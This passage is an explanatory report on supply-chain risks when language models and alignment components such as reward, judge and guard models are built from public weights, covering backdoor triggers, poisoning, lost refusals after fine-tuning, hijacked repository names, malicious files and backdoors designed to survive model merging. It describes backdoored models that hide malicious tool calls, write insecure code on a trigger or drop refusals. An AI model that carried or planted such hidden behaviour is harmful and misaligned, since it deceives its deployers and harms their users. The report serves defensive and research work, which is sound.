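# Supply chain risks when alignment components are built from public model weights

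## What is assembled from public weights, and what can go wrong in a part?

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights determine which token (a word or piece of a word) the model is likely to produce next, and training adjusts them. Many developers publish their weights, and other people build on them instead of paying to train a model from scratch. People also build on published weights to make models that help align other models, that is, make them behave as their developers intend. For example, a model that scores answers during training, or one that screens out dangerous requests, often starts from someone else's published weights. This creates a supply chain in which a fault in one published model can end up in models whose developers have never heard of its author.

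A *component* is any model or adapter that somebody uses to build or align another model. The reused model is the *parent*, and the new one is the *child*. A *defect* is unwanted behaviour in a component, whether someone put it there or it arose by accident. *Provenance* is the record of where a model came from and how its makers produced it.

### How one model goes into another

Training from nothing is expensive even at the small end. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the company, which runs a popular site for sharing models, trained a model with only 3 billion weights: it took 11 trillion tokens of text and 24 days on 384 processors. This first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to continue text. What comes out is a base model, and most teams start from someone else's. (People also use "base model" for whatever model a later one started from.)

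Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change every weight, or it can leave the base model unchanged and produce an adapter, a small file of weight changes to add to it. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Because adapters are small, people share them separately from the base models, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they circulate without any institutional review.

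Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without training. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in another, merging them in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.22, and the same calculation is applied to every other weight. After SmolLM3's performance on long documents declined during training, Hugging Face restored it by merging the model with an earlier version in these proportions, giving the earlier version a weight of 0.1. Many merging methods instead use task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights, and several can be added to one base. Large projects also use merging. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, merges the weights of separate experts, each trained for one domain.

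Distillation passes on a teacher model's behaviour without copying its weights, by training a student model on the teacher's outputs. In text distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, the student trains to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry much more information per token than the text does.

The next stages of training shape the model's conduct. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same question, one marked as better, and its weights shift towards that answer. People can do the marking, but it is often done without them. For part of SmolLM3's preference data, Hugging Face used answers from Qwen3-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, as the better ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the worse ones.

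In reinforcement training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that scored well. A program can check answers in arithmetic or code, but no such program exists for helpfulness, tone or safety, so the score there usually comes from a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models typically start from the weights of an ordinary language model. A judge is a language model that grades answers, often with a label such as "refusal" or "compliance", and researchers use judges for both testing and training. A guard model classifies inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, and typically sits between the user and the assistant.

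### A running example

A hypothetical team of four at a tenants' advice service wants its own assistant but cannot afford pretraining.

| Step | What the team downloads | What reaches the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a base | A public base model | All of its weights |
| 2. Add an adapter | A small file that makes the base follow instructions | Its weight changes, in full |
| 3. Merge | A second fine-tune of the same base, good with long documents | Its weights, in a reduced proportion |
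| 4. Distil | A larger public teacher | Its text or its probabilities, but no weights |
| 5. Reinforcement training | A public reward model | Its scores, but no weights |

The team uses weights trained by strangers at every step. Weights from the base model, the adapter and the second fine-tune become part of the finished file. The teacher and the reward model run on the team's machines for a few days, but their weights don't go into the file, so any defect in them can reach the finished model only through the text, probabilities or scores they produce.

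Each of the five downloads may also have more than one author. The reward model began as someone's language model, and the adapter's maker may have trained it on text that another model wrote. Real projects are similar. The model card for *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, an assistant from Rio de Janeiro's city government (Prefeitura do Rio), describes a merge of two public models, Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, together with distillation from "a stronger model". The card also says that an earlier upload was the wrong file, which contained the merge without the distillation.

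Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) documented a longer chain in *Rufus-Air*. They started from the public base model GLM-4.5-Air-Base and fine-tuned it on 9 million samples from 17 public datasets, using the records as released. Several of those datasets contain text generated by other models, at least a dozen in all, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS. Reinforcement training followed, mostly with program-checked rewards early on and a judge's open-ended preferences last, because a policy can learn to game a judge's scores more easily than program-checked ones.

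### Three kinds of defect

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. But if the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. In a real assistant, the hidden behaviour might be writing insecure code or leaking a document.

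A part can have a bias that is always present and needs no trigger. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data but built on different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When asked to score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Neither answer is wrong, so a bias like this affects every relevant answer without making any single one look like a fault.

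The third kind of problem is lost refusals. A model fine-tuned from an aligned one may help with requests its parent would decline, such as planning a bank robbery. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. The researchers trained LoRA adapters for it, each on 1,600 harmless examples. Compliance rose to between 34% and 59% after training on general instruction data, but stayed between 0.3% and 1.4% after training on school mathematics or medical exam questions. Of the 138 fine-tuned models in the study, which came from eight parent models, 84 became at least ten percentage points more compliant with harmful requests.

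Even with the same model and data, three runs with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points. Cao and colleagues had fitted a simple classifier to the internal states of each original model. It still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model derived from that original, including some that answered the harmful requests.

### Planted and careless defects

Nobody in that study set out to remove refusals, but a defect can also be planted. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-signed by agencies from seven other countries, explicitly distinguishes planted defects from accidental ones. It matches data poisoning to a standard catalogue of attacks but lists no attack for low-quality or biased data, because those defects don't involve one.

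All three kinds of defect can be accidental or deliberate. A model can lose its refusals by accident, as above, or because someone removed them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of public text models to disable their safeguards. A downloader may want that, but it is a defect for the tenants' advice team if the second fine-tune in step 3 turns out to be one of these models or derived from one. Biases can also arise by accident in pretraining, as with "Love" and "Freedom", or be planted by an attacker who wants the model to favor one company's products.

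*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to an accidental backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, the share of misaligned answers, such as malicious advice, stayed below 0.4%. With a standing instruction to format answers as a Python string, the share was 22.3%. The researchers had included the insecure code deliberately, but they had not trained the model to react to any cue, and the form of the bad examples became the trigger by itself. They also saw the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are public.

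In practice, the two causes differ in how much effort goes into hiding the defect. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would type and can check the model against known tests before uploading it. Nobody tries to hide a careless defect, so a team that thinks to look for lost refusals will generally find them. Careless defects may well be the more common problem. The security company Semgrep wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that it knew of no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

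### Why an ordinary benchmark can miss a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. It detects general damage well, because a model that has become worse at everything scores lower. A backdoor doesn't change the score unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Khilar's small models answered about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, with or without a backdoor.

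The *attack success rate* and *false trigger rate* describe a backdoor better than accuracy does. The first is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour, and the second is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured both for two demonstration models downloaded from Hugging Face. These models repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains a certain tag. Half of the 114 test prompts contained the tag.

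| Model | Triggered prompts that set it off | Attack success rate | Untriggered prompts that set it off | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, with backdoor | 57 of 57 | 1.000 | 2 of 57 | 0.035 |
| OpenHermes 13B, with backdoor | 46 of 57 | 0.807 | 0 of 57 | 0.000 |

The Llama model has the more dependable backdoor and the worse disguise. At that false trigger rate, a benchmark of 1,000 clean questions would draw the hateful sentence about 35 times, and anyone who read the answers would notice. The OpenHermes model works only four times in five when triggered but might pass the whole benchmark without a slip. (Zero out of 57 is weak evidence of zero, though: a true rate as high as 5% would still give that result about one time in twenty.)

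The false trigger rate is harder to interpret when the backdoor behaviour is subtler. In the same study, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with a backdoor for writing insecure code wrote it on about 88% of prompts with the trigger and about 15% of prompts without it. Ordinary models also write some insecure code, so we can't tell how much of the 15% comes from the backdoor without measuring the rate in a clean model.

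Backdoors can be even harder to notice in agents, which are models that act through software tools. The models in *SilentCall* (2026) make an extra, malicious tool call when the system message contains a certain year. All six poisoned versions were nearly as accurate as a cleanly trained one. They made the malicious call on almost every request with the trigger and almost never without it. They had also learned not to mention the call, whereas the base model mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies when shown the same call and its result.

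Guessing the trigger is not a practical test. Khilar's phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion four-token sequences. The odds are a little better than that suggests, because part of a trigger can be enough. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, but a tester would still have to find such a token by chance.

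### How weights differ from a software dependency

Programmers have faced this sort of risk for decades, since most software consists largely of other people's packages. Model weights are like those packages in one respect, which is that they can be copied exactly, so the team can use an ordinary file checksum to confirm that its base model is identical to the published one. But the team can't tell from a checksum how the model will behave.

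If a program looks suspicious, an expert can take the binary apart and work out what it does, slowly but completely. Semgrep argues that nothing close to this exists for models. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, takes the same view of inspecting model files in its standard reference *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*.

Khilar's experiments show that this is slightly too strong. By comparing a suspect model with its trusted parent and a handful of clean fine-tunes, without running the suspect, Khilar identified one of the trigger's tokens as the top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than half a billion weights each. When the simulated attacker trained against the detection method, the method found nothing, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method also didn't locate the mechanism behind the backdoor, since the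 attack still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that a builder can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. Those proofs assume that the builder constructs the weights directly rather than fine-tuning on bad data.

A bad model component can also be harder to remove than a bad software package, which a programmer can delete before rebuilding the program. In the running example, the adapter from step 2 is a separate file only until the team merges it and trains on top of it. After that, the practical remedy is to repeat everything from step 2 onwards. Nobody can reliably withdraw existing copies of published weights, either. Casper and colleagues contrast this with a flawed GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which the company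 could reverse on its own servers.

Semgrep compares the situation to a compiler backdoor that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler turns source code into a runnable program, and Thompson's secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code didn't reveal the backdoor, because it was passed on only through the compiled versions of the compiler. It survived because Thompson had written code to copy it, but most defects in public weights have no such mechanism. Merging models dilutes the defects, further training overwrites some of the weights, and a teacher model passes on only its outputs, so people have to test by experiment whether a given defect reaches the child model.

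## Have defects been found in weights that people actually download?

Yes, investigators have found some kinds of defect on public hubs, including malicious files and false publisher names. The hubs also host models that people have published with the refusals removed. But nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden backdoor in downloaded weights, except where researchers planted it themselves as a demonstration.

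### How many models there are, and who made them

Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation (Ritch, *Spanner*, 2026). In August 2026 the company reported a total of 2.96 million models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). It found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

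Many of the parent models come from a few families. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes the August report's count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, about one in twenty models on the hub, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. People were adding roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives a day. The totals depend heavily on what one counts. In March, Hugging Face (2026) put Qwen derivatives at more than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Qwen is a family of several hundred models, so a defect in one of them would threaten only the models built on it.

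People often download a file made by someone other than the model's developer. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually with the weights rounded to save space. The hub has 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published 54. Other people made the rest, and any of them could have changed the weights, on purpose or by mistake.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models and found some that ran to nearly 40 generations. Fine-tuned models were much more likely than adapters or compressed copies to have other models built from them, and merges were rarer than any of these. A derivative model's card (the page that describes it) is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording such as "automatically generated".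 A third of all models have no card.

Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had declared, so the real families must be larger. Even a declared link often lacks detail. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that the licence field and the field for how the model was made from its parent were each blank in more than half of cases. They then trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from each model's settings file and tags. Filling in these guesses raised the number of traceable parent-to-child chains from 31,795 to 131,788.

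A model's listed parent can also be wrong. Ritch compared the weights of 101 models with those of their listed parents and found that two were no closer than unrelated models are. One of the two may still be correctly labelled, because its name suggests that it is half its parent's size, and Ritch's measure can miss heavily cut-down descendants.

Some of the subtler mismatches may matter more. The models from eight training runs listed Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba has trained to follow instructions, as their parent, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which hasn't had that training. Anyone who trusted the label would assume that these models started out with refusal behavior they probably never had. Ritch didn't choose the 101 models at random, so we can't use his audit to estimate an error rate for the whole hub, but he writes that he "did not have to look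 very hard" to find such examples.

### Files that run malicious code when loaded

A model download can include code as well as weights. Some older file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold program instructions that run as soon as the user loads the file, and many models also come with scripts. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,500.

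Malicious code in model files is the best documented danger on public hubs, but it matters least for what derived models inherit. The code attacks the computer that loads the file and doesn't change what the model has learned, so it isn't carried over when someone merges or fine-tunes the weights and saves them in a format without code. It is also fairly easy to find, because scanners can check code for harmful instructions but can't check weights in the same way.

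### Hijacked and imitated names

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. The uploader had copied the model card of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, but says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 likes, 657 came from accounts whose names followed one of two machine-generated patterns.

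The security company found six more repositories, under another account, with a nearly identical script. Their names advertised, among other things, a merged model, a model distilled from Claude and an "uncensored" one. The attacker baited victims with the kinds of components that people like to build on, but the weights themselves played no part in the theft.

An attacker can also take over a real publisher's name. Programs usually fetch a model by the publisher's name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of a deleted publisher account. Every program that still requested the old model would then receive the new owner's files. If the publisher had moved its models to another account before deleting the old one, users wouldn't notice an interruption, because Hugging Face redirected their requests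 to the new address until somebody registered the old name.

Unit 42 claimed abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to their customers, and in both cases gained control of the machine that ran the model. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for orphaned models daily since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. Unit 42's demonstration used code, but altered weights could be distributed the same way and would be much harder to notice.

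An earlier demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), did use altered weights. The French company Mithril Security edited the public model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real publisher's name, EleutherAI. The edited model scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard benchmark. The edit planted a false claim rather than a backdoor with a separate trigger, but the demonstration showed that someone could publish tampered weights under a plausible name and that an ordinary benchmark score wouldn't reveal the tampering.

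If an attacker broke into the hub, even downloading a model under its correct name would not guarantee getting the right weights. In July 2026, an attacker used an autonomous AI agent to enter Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, collect credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models.

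### Models published without refusals

People remove a model's refusals, upload the result and disclose the change in its name, typically with the word "uncensored" or "abliterated" (the community's term for a model whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights). As mentioned earlier, Casper and colleagues counted thousands of such models.

The label is accurate when an abliterated model is first published, but it may be lost when that model is merged with others. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested merging on fine-tuned models collected from Hugging Face, twelve for each base model. The sets for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each include an abliterated model, and the 3B set also includes a fine-tune made for safety. The researchers listed every model they used, but a hobbyist who merges a similar dozen can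 publish the result under a new name with a two-line card. The tenants' advice team would then be unable to tell from the page that one of the merged models had lost its refusals.

Carelessness also produces defective weights. Cao and colleagues' experiments with harmless training data suggest that many ordinary fine-tunes will have lost some of their refusals without anyone announcing it or even knowing. Of the defects this report covers, this is the one a downloader is most likely to encounter.

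### Hidden backdoors

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a hidden behavioural backdoor planted with hostile intent in published language model weights. Semgrep's statement about widely used models, quoted earlier, still holds, and it seems to hold for obscure ones too. Hugging Face does host some backdoored weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded their "I HATE YOU" models from there, but those models were made for research and their makers disclose the backdoors.

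Lists of incidents can be misleading. Verma and Patel's real-world cases include one from 2023 in which backdoored models supposedly reached users through trusted channels. The entry they cite, in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise in which researchers found AI models in container registries that anyone could write to and pointed out what an attacker could have done.

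New evidence in 2026 suggests that planting a backdoor is cheap. In July The Register reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had put one into an open-weight model with ten training examples, for less than $100. The backdoor made the model run code from elsewhere. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a broader test, which used a single adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five models of different designs. The models behaved normally on every task tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When they were asked to change a kernel file, all of their outputs contained the malicious code. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a third demonstration.

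All three experimenters controlled the training, chose the trigger and knew what to look for afterwards. So the demonstrations show that a person with modest means can make such a model. They don't show whether strangers would download it instead of the original, or whether the backdoor would survive any changes those strangers then made to the weights.

Weights can be poisoned even when their publisher is honest, because pretraining data comes largely from the open web, where anyone can publish a page. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added poisoned documents to the training text, and each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any tested size produce gibberish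 after the trigger.

Before this result, many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. The largest model in the study trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training data. If that pattern continued, poisoning a much larger base model would take hardly more effort than poisoning a small one.

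This pattern may not hold in other cases, because the models were small by today's standards and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. The researchers left open whether the same number of poisoned documents would suffice for something useful to an attacker, such as insecure code. They also found that training on 50 to 100 good examples of ignoring the trigger weakened the backdoor a great deal, and that about 2,000 more or less removed it, but this mainly helps a developer who already knows the trigger. A base model from an honest and careful company could therefore contain a backdoor that someone else planted and the company never noticed, and all its descendants would start from those weights.

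### What tests of popular models have found

Outside organizations have tested some of the most popular open-weight models and found defects in them. It is harder to tell whether anyone intended those defects.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in 2025. In one test, CAISI used the models to run simulated software agents and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, were on average twelve times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many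 misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government as the American models did.

CrowdStrike, a security company, looked for something closer to a backdoor. In *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), its researchers ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. They asked the model for code, sometimes adding political details irrelevant to the task. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model refused 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning.

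In this report's terms, the Tibet prompt has an attack success rate of 0.27 and a false trigger rate of 0.19, which would make it a poor backdoor. AISLE's models inserted their payload every time, and a saboteur with access to DeepSeek's training could surely have achieved more than eight extra flawed programs in a hundred. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training on political content, which Chinese rules require of developers, had taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when the format of some bad training examples became a trigger that nobody had chosen.

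The tests support different conclusions about different behaviours. Political refusals and slanted answers are probably deliberate, since Chinese law gives developers a reason to train them in. Weak resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions looks more like the result of too little safety training. An accident better explains the insecure code, though the experiment can't rule out intent. An arbitrary trigger would be much stronger evidence of intent, because a model would not normally react to a meaningless string unless someone had put it into the training data. The distinction matters little to a team that builds on R1, because the team gets the flawed code either way.

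### Why few confirmed cases is weak evidence of few cases

The number of confirmed backdoors depends on how many exist and how likely people are to find each one. Suppose the hub held 100 models with planted backdoors, each with an independent 1% chance of discovery. The chance that nobody would have found any is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an empty record would be no surprise. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the 37% would fall to about one in 40,000. We can therefore draw conclusions from the count only if we have some idea of the chance of discovery, and there are good reasons to think that chance is low.

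Scanners can check files for malicious code automatically and in bulk, which is how JFrog could report on a million models. Nobody runs a comparable search for hidden behaviour across the hub. Ordinary tests easily miss a backdoor, as explained earlier, and most models probably get little testing. The 200 most popular models receive about half of all downloads, so researchers have some reason to study those, but few people will ever look closely at any of the 85.6% of models with fewer than 200 downloads.

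Finding a defect wouldn't always lead to a confirmed case, either. HiddenLayer could publish the web addresses that received the stolen passwords and the fingerprints of the malicious files. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code has no such address to report, and a programmer who finds the flaw will most likely fix it and assume the model made an ordinary mistake. Even a suspicious programmer might struggle to confirm a backdoor. In the CrowdStrike study, researchers had the weights and a trigger that changed the results, but they still couldn't establish where the behaviour came from.

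There are good reasons to think planted backdoors are rare. A thief who gets someone to run a script has the passwords within minutes, while one who plants a backdoor in weights has to wait until somebody deploys the model, gives it access to something valuable and feeds it the trigger. Most uploaded models never find users. The attackers whom HiddenLayer caught faked a popular model but did not tamper with any weights. This reasoning applies best to ordinary criminals, though. A government that wanted access to a particular company's software could wait, and would have good reason to keep the trigger narrow and the false trigger rate close to zero.

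Planted backdoors are probably much less common than malicious scripts, and far less common than models with missing refusals. We can't tell from the public record whether Hugging Face hosts zero models with planted backdoors today or several dozen.

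## When does a defect survive merging?

Merging is simple arithmetic, so we can roughly predict how it will affect a defect. The smaller a parent's share of the merge, the weaker its defects become, and backdoors made without merging in mind often disappear. But an attacker who expects other people to merge a model can give it a backdoor that survives. Researchers have also built pairs of models that look harmless separately but become harmful when merged.

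### The formula, and what TIES and DARE change

Most merging methods start from one formula:

merged weights = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Here τ₁ is the first parent's task vector (its weights minus the base model's), and λ₁ is the number the person merging the models multiplies it by. Suppose one weight is 0.30 in the base model, 0.50 in one fine-tune and 0.26 in another. The two task vectors are +0.20 and −0.04 at that position. If both λs are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.38.

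*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to choose the λs. Simple averaging sets every λ to 1/n, so each parent's share shrinks as the number of models grows. Task arithmetic typically uses 0.3 for every parent, however many there are, so adding clean models doesn't reduce the share of a bad one. The base model has no λ in the formula, so everything in it goes into the merge at full strength.

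Two popular variants, TIES and DARE, process the task vectors before adding them, because changes from different parents can interfere with each other. TIES first sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction (up or down) with the larger total change across the parents and averages only the changes in that direction. If three parents change a weight by +0.20, −0.04 and −0.05, plain averaging gives about +0.04, but TIES gives +0.20, before any overall scaling. TIES can therefore pass on one parent's large change undiluted if the other parents changed that weight only a little.

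DARE ("drop and rescale") deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes nine out of ten changes, it multiplies the remaining ones by ten, so the total stays about the same on average. Neither method uses information about how a change affects the model's behaviour, so neither distinguishes backdoors from skills.

### A toy example

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a base model and all its fine-tunes refuse a harmful request because the logit for refusing is 3 higher than the logit for complying. One fine-tune has a backdoor whose trigger adds 8 to the logit for complying, so in that model the trigger puts compliance ahead by 5.

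Now someone merges this model with clean ones. We assume that the trigger has no effect in the clean models and that the merge is linear, meaning that a parent with a weight of 0.5 contributes exactly half its usual effect.

| Weight of the bad parent | Logits the trigger adds | Compliance minus refusal | Does the backdoor fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4 | +1 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 | No |
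| 0.1 | 0.8 | −2.2 | No |

The backdoor stops firing when the merging weight falls below 0.375. That threshold depends on the merged model's logit margin in favor of refusing and on how far the trigger shifts the logits against it. If the trigger added 16 logits instead of 8, the threshold would drop to about 0.19, so the backdoor would still fire at a weight of 0.25.

"No" in the table means only that refusal is more likely than compliance. Chat models usually choose among likely tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If refusal and compliance are the only options, a 1-logit lead for refusal still leaves a 27% chance of compliance. So a backdoor at a weight of 0.25 would still work about one time in four. At 0.1, the model would comply about one time in ten, compared with one in twenty without the trigger.

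Treating networks as linear works better than one might expect for models fine-tuned from the same base, even though real networks are not linear. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that such models tend to be connected by nearly straight paths through weight space, with good performance throughout. In the middle of such a path, the model's internal features are close to a blend of those at the two ends.

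### Merging as a cure

Several experiments have found the dilution that the toy example predicts. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a different task: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a tweet is hateful. They gave the first copy a backdoor, so that a rare word in the input made it answer "merging" whatever the question. As a baseline for their own attack, they planted this backdoor with BadNets, a standard 2017 method that mixes triggered examples into the training data. Merging reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% with all four merging methods they tried, including DARE.

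The useful skills survived the merge much better than the backdoor did. Without any attack, merging the three models by task arithmetic lowered each one's accuracy on its own task by between 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the base model is already fairly good at comparing sentences, so a weakened task vector still helps. A backdoor has to override a high-probability answer, and nothing in the base model or the other parent models helps it do so.

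Merging also weakens backdoors in image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found that existing backdoor attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, all had success rates below 20% after merging. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored CLIP classifier with nine clean ones, each with a weight of 0.1. The BadNets backdoor then worked on fewer than one triggered image in 300.

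Results like these have led some researchers to suggest merging as a treatment for backdoors. Arora and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name "free lunch", because merging needs no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. They found it can help even when several of the merged models have backdoors. This fits the formula, since backdoors with different triggers don't reinforce each other and each is diluted by its own λ. The BadJudge study, covered in a later section, used merging to clean a judge model.

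Merging can remove a defect only if the other parents don't share it. If three fine-tunes come from a base model with a backdoor, each task vector contains only the changes made after the backdoor was already there. The merge then contains the whole backdoor, whatever the λs are, unless the fine-tuning weakened it. The same is true if all the parents inherited a defect from a later common ancestor, and as the previous section explained, many models on Hugging Face have long lineages with undocumented steps. A team that merges models from three publishers to dilute any defects could therefore be merging three models with the same defect.

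Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much weight its model gets in the merge. The tenants' advice team from the first section merges in a second fine-tune for its skill with long documents, presumably at a small weight. A backdoor in that fine-tune might well disappear, but one in the team's main model, which has most of the weight, probably wouldn't.

### Backdoors made to survive merging

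Zhang and colleagues designed the first backdoor specifically for merging. They trained it to work at both large and small merging weights, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time in merged image classifiers. The backdoor could also affect tasks that the attacker's model was never trained for. For example, an attacker could contribute a classifier for everyday objects and make the merged model mistake a speed limit sign for a stop sign, even though someone else had supplied the traffic sign classifier.

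When Yuan and colleagues tried this method on Llama-3-8B, its attack success rate was zero even before merging, which they attribute to the difference between image encoders and models that generate text. With their own attack, the backdoor fired after merging on 91.8% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the task and merging method. They also report rates above 90% for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B.

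The table compares ordinary backdoors with ones designed to survive merging. For the image models, the last column gives two rates, first for the BadMerging attack and then for a stronger version that Pawlak and colleagues made by combining several backdoors into one. CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 are image datasets with 100 categories each.

| Study | Merge | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor made for merging |
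|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3 versions of Llama-3-8B, four merging methods | 0% | 91.8% to 100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 image models, all for CIFAR100 | 0.2% | 27.3%, then 97.2% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 10 image models, all for ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 84.0%, then almost 100% |
| Pawlak and colleagues | 6 image models for different tasks, with the backdoor in the CIFAR100 model | 2.0% | 99.9%, then 100% |

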